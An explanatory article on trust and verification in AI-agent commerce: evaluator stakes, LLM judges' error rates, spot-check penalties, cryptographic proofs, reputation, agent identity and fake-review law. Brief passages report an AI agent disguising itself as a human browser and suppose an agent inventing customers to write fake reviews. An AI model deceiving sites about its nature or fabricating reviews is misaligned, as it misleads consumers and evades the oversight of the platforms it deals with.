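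Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, calculate how large evaluators' stakes must be to prevent bribery. An evaluator with no stake risks only its future fees, so a new account is cheap to bribe. Suppose t evaluators must approve a job, and each loses a stake b with probability q if it approves bad work. Bribery doesn't pay if

b > g/(tq),

where g is what the briber would gain. To protect $100 with three evaluators and a 10% chance of a penalty, each stake must exceed $333. When quality is a matter of opinion, there may be no evidence that could convict a dishonest evaluator. In that case q is zero and no stake is large enough.

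### How good are the evaluators' decisions?

Sun and colleagues tested the escrow on calculating a document's digital fingerprint, a task that a program can check. They constructed cases with dishonest and unresponsive evaluators, so the results show what can go wrong rather than how often it does. When the evaluator had full control, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. An automatic check stopped payment for the wrong submissions, but eight correct ones still went unpaid because the evaluator had to start the check. When providers could start it themselves, the escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions.

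Few jobs are this easy to check. Critics in the *ERC-8183* discussion noted that escrow is nothing new, and one operator of a similar system said the hard part was building a reliable evaluator for subjective work. Sun and colleagues took 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, treated 48 as good enough and 72 as too poor, and had fourteen models judge them. One of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the poor answers and failed to approve 19 of the good ones.

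Requiring approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, hardly helped. Of the 19 poor answers, 17 still passed, and the other two failed only because Gemma gave no usable verdict. Larger committees did no better than smaller ones. Majority votes by one, three, five or seven small models typically approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers. Shared mistakes weaken these checks, just as they do when AI agents rate one another.

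### Protecting a one-cent payment

Base's *accepting payments*, a guide for developers, gives one cent as an example price for an x402 request and states that there is no minimum. Suppose a reliable evaluation costs at least $1. Checking a one-cent purchase would then cost at least 100 times its price and save the buyer at most one cent. Even if a tenth of sellers cheated, a $1 check would be worthwhile only for purchases above $10.

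Less reliable checks cost much less. One evaluation company in the *ERC-8183* discussion reports that two inexpensive models can check a ten-cent query for about a tenth of a cent. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and recording a verdict on a blockchain can cost more than a one-cent payment. SENTINEL, another service, judges the provider's track record. According to its specification, it does not check whether a particular piece of work is correct, so a buyer that uses it still relies on reputation.

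A platform can reduce the cost by checking a random sample of deals and imposing a large penalty on sellers it catches. If it checks a fraction s of deals, a seller that cheats gains g and expects to lose s times the penalty P. Cheating doesn't pay if

P > g/s.

If each deal is worth one cent and each check costs $1, checking one deal in 1,000 costs a tenth of a cent per deal, and the penalty must exceed $10 to deter cheating. Checking one in 10,000 cuts the cost to a hundredth of a cent per deal but raises the minimum penalty to $100. If a check detects cheating only half the time, these penalties must double.

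Large penalties make mistaken verdicts more harmful. If 2% of checks on honest sellers wrongly find fraud, an honest seller in the first example will pay the $10 penalty about once in 50,000 deals. A large business could absorb that, but a hobbyist with 200 one-cent sales a month would lose five months' revenue at once.

The platform also needs evidence it can examine after the sale. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's actions and stores a commitment to the record on the Base blockchain, so that later changes can be detected. The fee was between $0.0009 and $0.005 per session. That is up to half the value of a one-cent purchase, but an agent that makes many purchases in a session could spread the cost across them.

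### When can a seller escape the penalty?

A seller with no stake can escape a penalty by abandoning its account, and as Gatta and colleagues note, the account's controller may face few other consequences. The seller must therefore deposit the penalty in escrow before the deal and leave it there until any check is complete. The platform must also choose unpredictably which deals to check, or the seller will cheat only on those it knows the platform won't check.

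Even a seller that has deposited the full $10 can still profit from cheating if it makes many deals before the first verdict. If verdicts take a day and the seller cheats on 5,000 one-cent deals in that time, it gains $50. The platform will check about five of those deals and impose $50 in penalties, but it can collect only $10. The deposit has to grow with the number of deals that are still open to checking, just as the stake in the earlier model grows with the seller's volume.

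*AgentCity* (2026) calculates that an agent would have to lock up a deposit of about $376,000 to take part in a $100,000 job under its rules. At an annual return of 5%, this costs only about $52 a day in forgone returns, so the main obstacle is raising the money. The paper suggests that small agents could pool their deposits, although each would then share the risk that another member cheats.

### What can a technical check prove?

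Some checks replace the evaluator's opinion with technical evidence. ERC-8004 reserved its validation registry for the results of these checks, but researchers found no working version of the registry. The table compares four methods.

| Check | What it can show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task | Someone else gets the same result from the same inputs | A checker with the same model and settings that doesn't collude with the seller |
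| Zero-knowledge proof | A specified calculation produced this result, even if some of the data stay secret | Sound cryptography and the right choice of calculation |
| Attested hardware | A particular program ran inside a protected chip | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security |
| Open challenge | Nobody successfully disputed the result before a deadline | Someone with the skill and motive to look for errors |

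If an agent sells research summaries, a proof or a protected chip could reveal that its owner had switched to a weaker model, or that the agent had skipped a step that the agreed program included. But a good model that follows every step can still write a misleading summary. Repeating the task may not reveal whether a summary is misleading either, because a language model can give different answers to the same request or make the same mistake twice.

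Sun and colleagues explain that a proof can show that work is acceptable only if buyer and seller have defined "acceptable" as a calculation. This is easy for sorting a list, where the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a useful summary. Of the twelve agent-commerce systems and standards they assessed, seven offered some assurance that accepted work met the requirements, but only under extra assumptions. The other five offered none.

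Cryptographic proofs are also expensive for small payments. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* reports tests of payments that go through only with a valid proof. With a small model, each payment used about 970,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that determines blockchain fees. The simplest Ethereum transfer uses 21,000. Batching payments and making other changes cut gas use by about 84%, but it was still roughly seven times that of a simple transfer.

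### Checking more when more is at stake

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) combines outside checks with reputation. In its design, an agent has a separate record for each kind of work, and each entry shows how rigorously the result was checked. Buyers can demand stricter checks and larger deposits for riskier jobs, or from agents with little track record.

In their example, a buyer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, all checked by automated scanners. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers found 85% of the audits successful. A single overall score would probably favour α. Under the proposed design, the buyer ignores the debugging records and prefers β.

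Keeping separate records is sensible, but each one contains less evidence. With 30 audits and an 85% success rate, β's true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 94%. The design also ranks checks by rigour without specifying how many automated tests are worth one expert review. Chishti and colleagues have not built or tested the system, so nobody knows whether it would choose better agents than a simple score would.

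*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that a buyer can spend less on monitoring agents it trusts more. This carries a risk, because in Gatta and colleagues' model, sellers with the best reputations can have the most to gain from cheating. If a platform checks such a seller half as often, it has to double the penalty to get the same deterrent effect.

### Who is behind the agent?

Deposits and bans work better when a platform knows whom it is dealing with, but an agent's stated name is poor evidence of its identity. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that claimed to come from a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent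 visits that the security company Cequence counted across five industries that week.

A real AI agent can also pose as an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec describes one that visited a telecom company's site up to 32,000 times a day. Its response to a browser update exposed it. Human customers took about two weeks to install the update, but nearly all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours. All these figures come from Cequence, which sells bot protection.

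*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes testing whether a visitor is an AI agent or a simple script. Such a test could make mass abuse more expensive, but an attacker can use a language model to pass it, and frequent tests slow down ordinary agents. The test also doesn't identify who runs the agent. There are three main ways to establish more than whether a visitor is an agent.

**Agent identifiers.** If an agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, a site can confirm that it is the same agent as last time, but its owner can still run a thousand others. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that checking credentials at every interaction may become too expensive as the number of agents grows, and reports that the field has no basic measurements of this cost.

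A platform can verify who owns an agent by asking for a passport, a company registration or a bank account, which gives victims someone to sue. The main objections are that this creates a record of who runs which agents and excludes people without the right documents. An outside company could hold the documents and release a name only after a serious complaint. That would limit what the platform learns, but the company's database could still leak.

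**Proof of personhood** shows that a real, unique person is behind an agent without revealing who they are. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a system that works with x402 and lets people share such a proof with their agents. If all of one person's agents carry the same anonymous code on a platform, the platform can count their reviews as one and ban them all together. A seller who wanted fifty fake reviews to count separately would then need to recruit fifty people or rent their credentials.

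World, the company behind AgentKit, verifies people by scanning their irises, which they could not change if the data leaked. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting such data in Spain. World responds that its scanners delete the images by default and that websites see only an anonymous proof. This addresses concerns about tracking by websites better than concerns about the scan itself.

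People who live far from a scanner, or who refuse to use one, would also lose access. A platform could accept other kinds of proof, but someone who qualified in two ways might then get two identities. It could instead let unverified agents trade if they put down larger deposits, but that would put poorer users at a disadvantage. Anonymity also hurts victims, because a court can't make an anonymous person pay, even if the platform can ban them.

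### Who is legally responsible for fake reviews?

Consumer law generally holds the business responsible for a fake review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It also prohibits them from buying reviews that they knew, or should have known, were fake. The Commission gave AI-generated reviews as an example of fake reviews, and courts can fine businesses that knowingly break the rule.

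Review sites' legal duties differ between countries. The US rule does not apply to a site that merely hosts other people's reviews. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. European Union law bans traders from commissioning false reviews, and from claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check.

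Blame is harder to assign if an owner tells an agent to "improve our rating" and the agent decides to invent customers. The owner may have broken the US rule, but a fine would depend on what the owner knew or should have known. These are also consumer protection laws, so they may not cover feedback that one company's agent leaves for another's in an ERC-8004 registry. Moltbook's terms make users responsible for their agents, but a site's terms don't determine what an outside victim can claim in court.

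### Changing the rules for everyone

Even honest, identifiable owners can end up worse off when each chooses the agent that serves them best. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that a mediator, meaning a third party such as a platform, should sometimes intervene. The mediator can restrict what agents do, pay owners to make different choices, recommend actions, or decide what information to reveal.

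In one of their games, two owners choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool strengthens owner 2's bargaining position. The first number in each cell is owner 1's payoff and the second is owner 2's.

| | Owner 1: expensive | Owner 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 2: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
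| Owner 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Owner 2: expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Owner 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Owner 1 does better with the cheap model in every row. Owner 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool in both columns. They therefore get 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total, although both would do better if they both used expensive models and no tool.

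If a platform bans the tool, both owners still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. But owner 2 loses 0.05 and could reasonably object. A payment of 0.10 from owner 1 to owner 2 would leave both better off than before the ban.

The platform would have to know these payoffs and be able to enforce the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the payoffs for illustration. On Moltbook, it was often hard to separate the effects of firm limits from those of other changes. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that badly designed rules can reduce welfare or discourage innovation. They recommend intervening only when there is evidence of a problem, explaining the reasons openly, and limiting individual participants' losses. They also suggest counting outsiders, such as the tool's developer, as stakeholders.

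They don't settle who should control the mediator, and another of their games shows why this matters. Two owners must choose the same message format. If both choose ordinary language, owner 1 gets 5 and owner 2 gets 3. If both choose a structured format, owner 1 gets 3 and owner 2 gets 5. If their choices differ, each gets −2. A mediator can promise owner 1 a bonus of 6 for using ordinary language when owner 2 does not. Owner 1 will then always choose ordinary language, so owner 2 will too, and the mediator never has to pay. The same promise to owner 2 about the structured format would lead both to choose that format instead. Both outcomes have a total of 8, so requiring the mediator to maximise total welfare would not stop it from favouring one owner.
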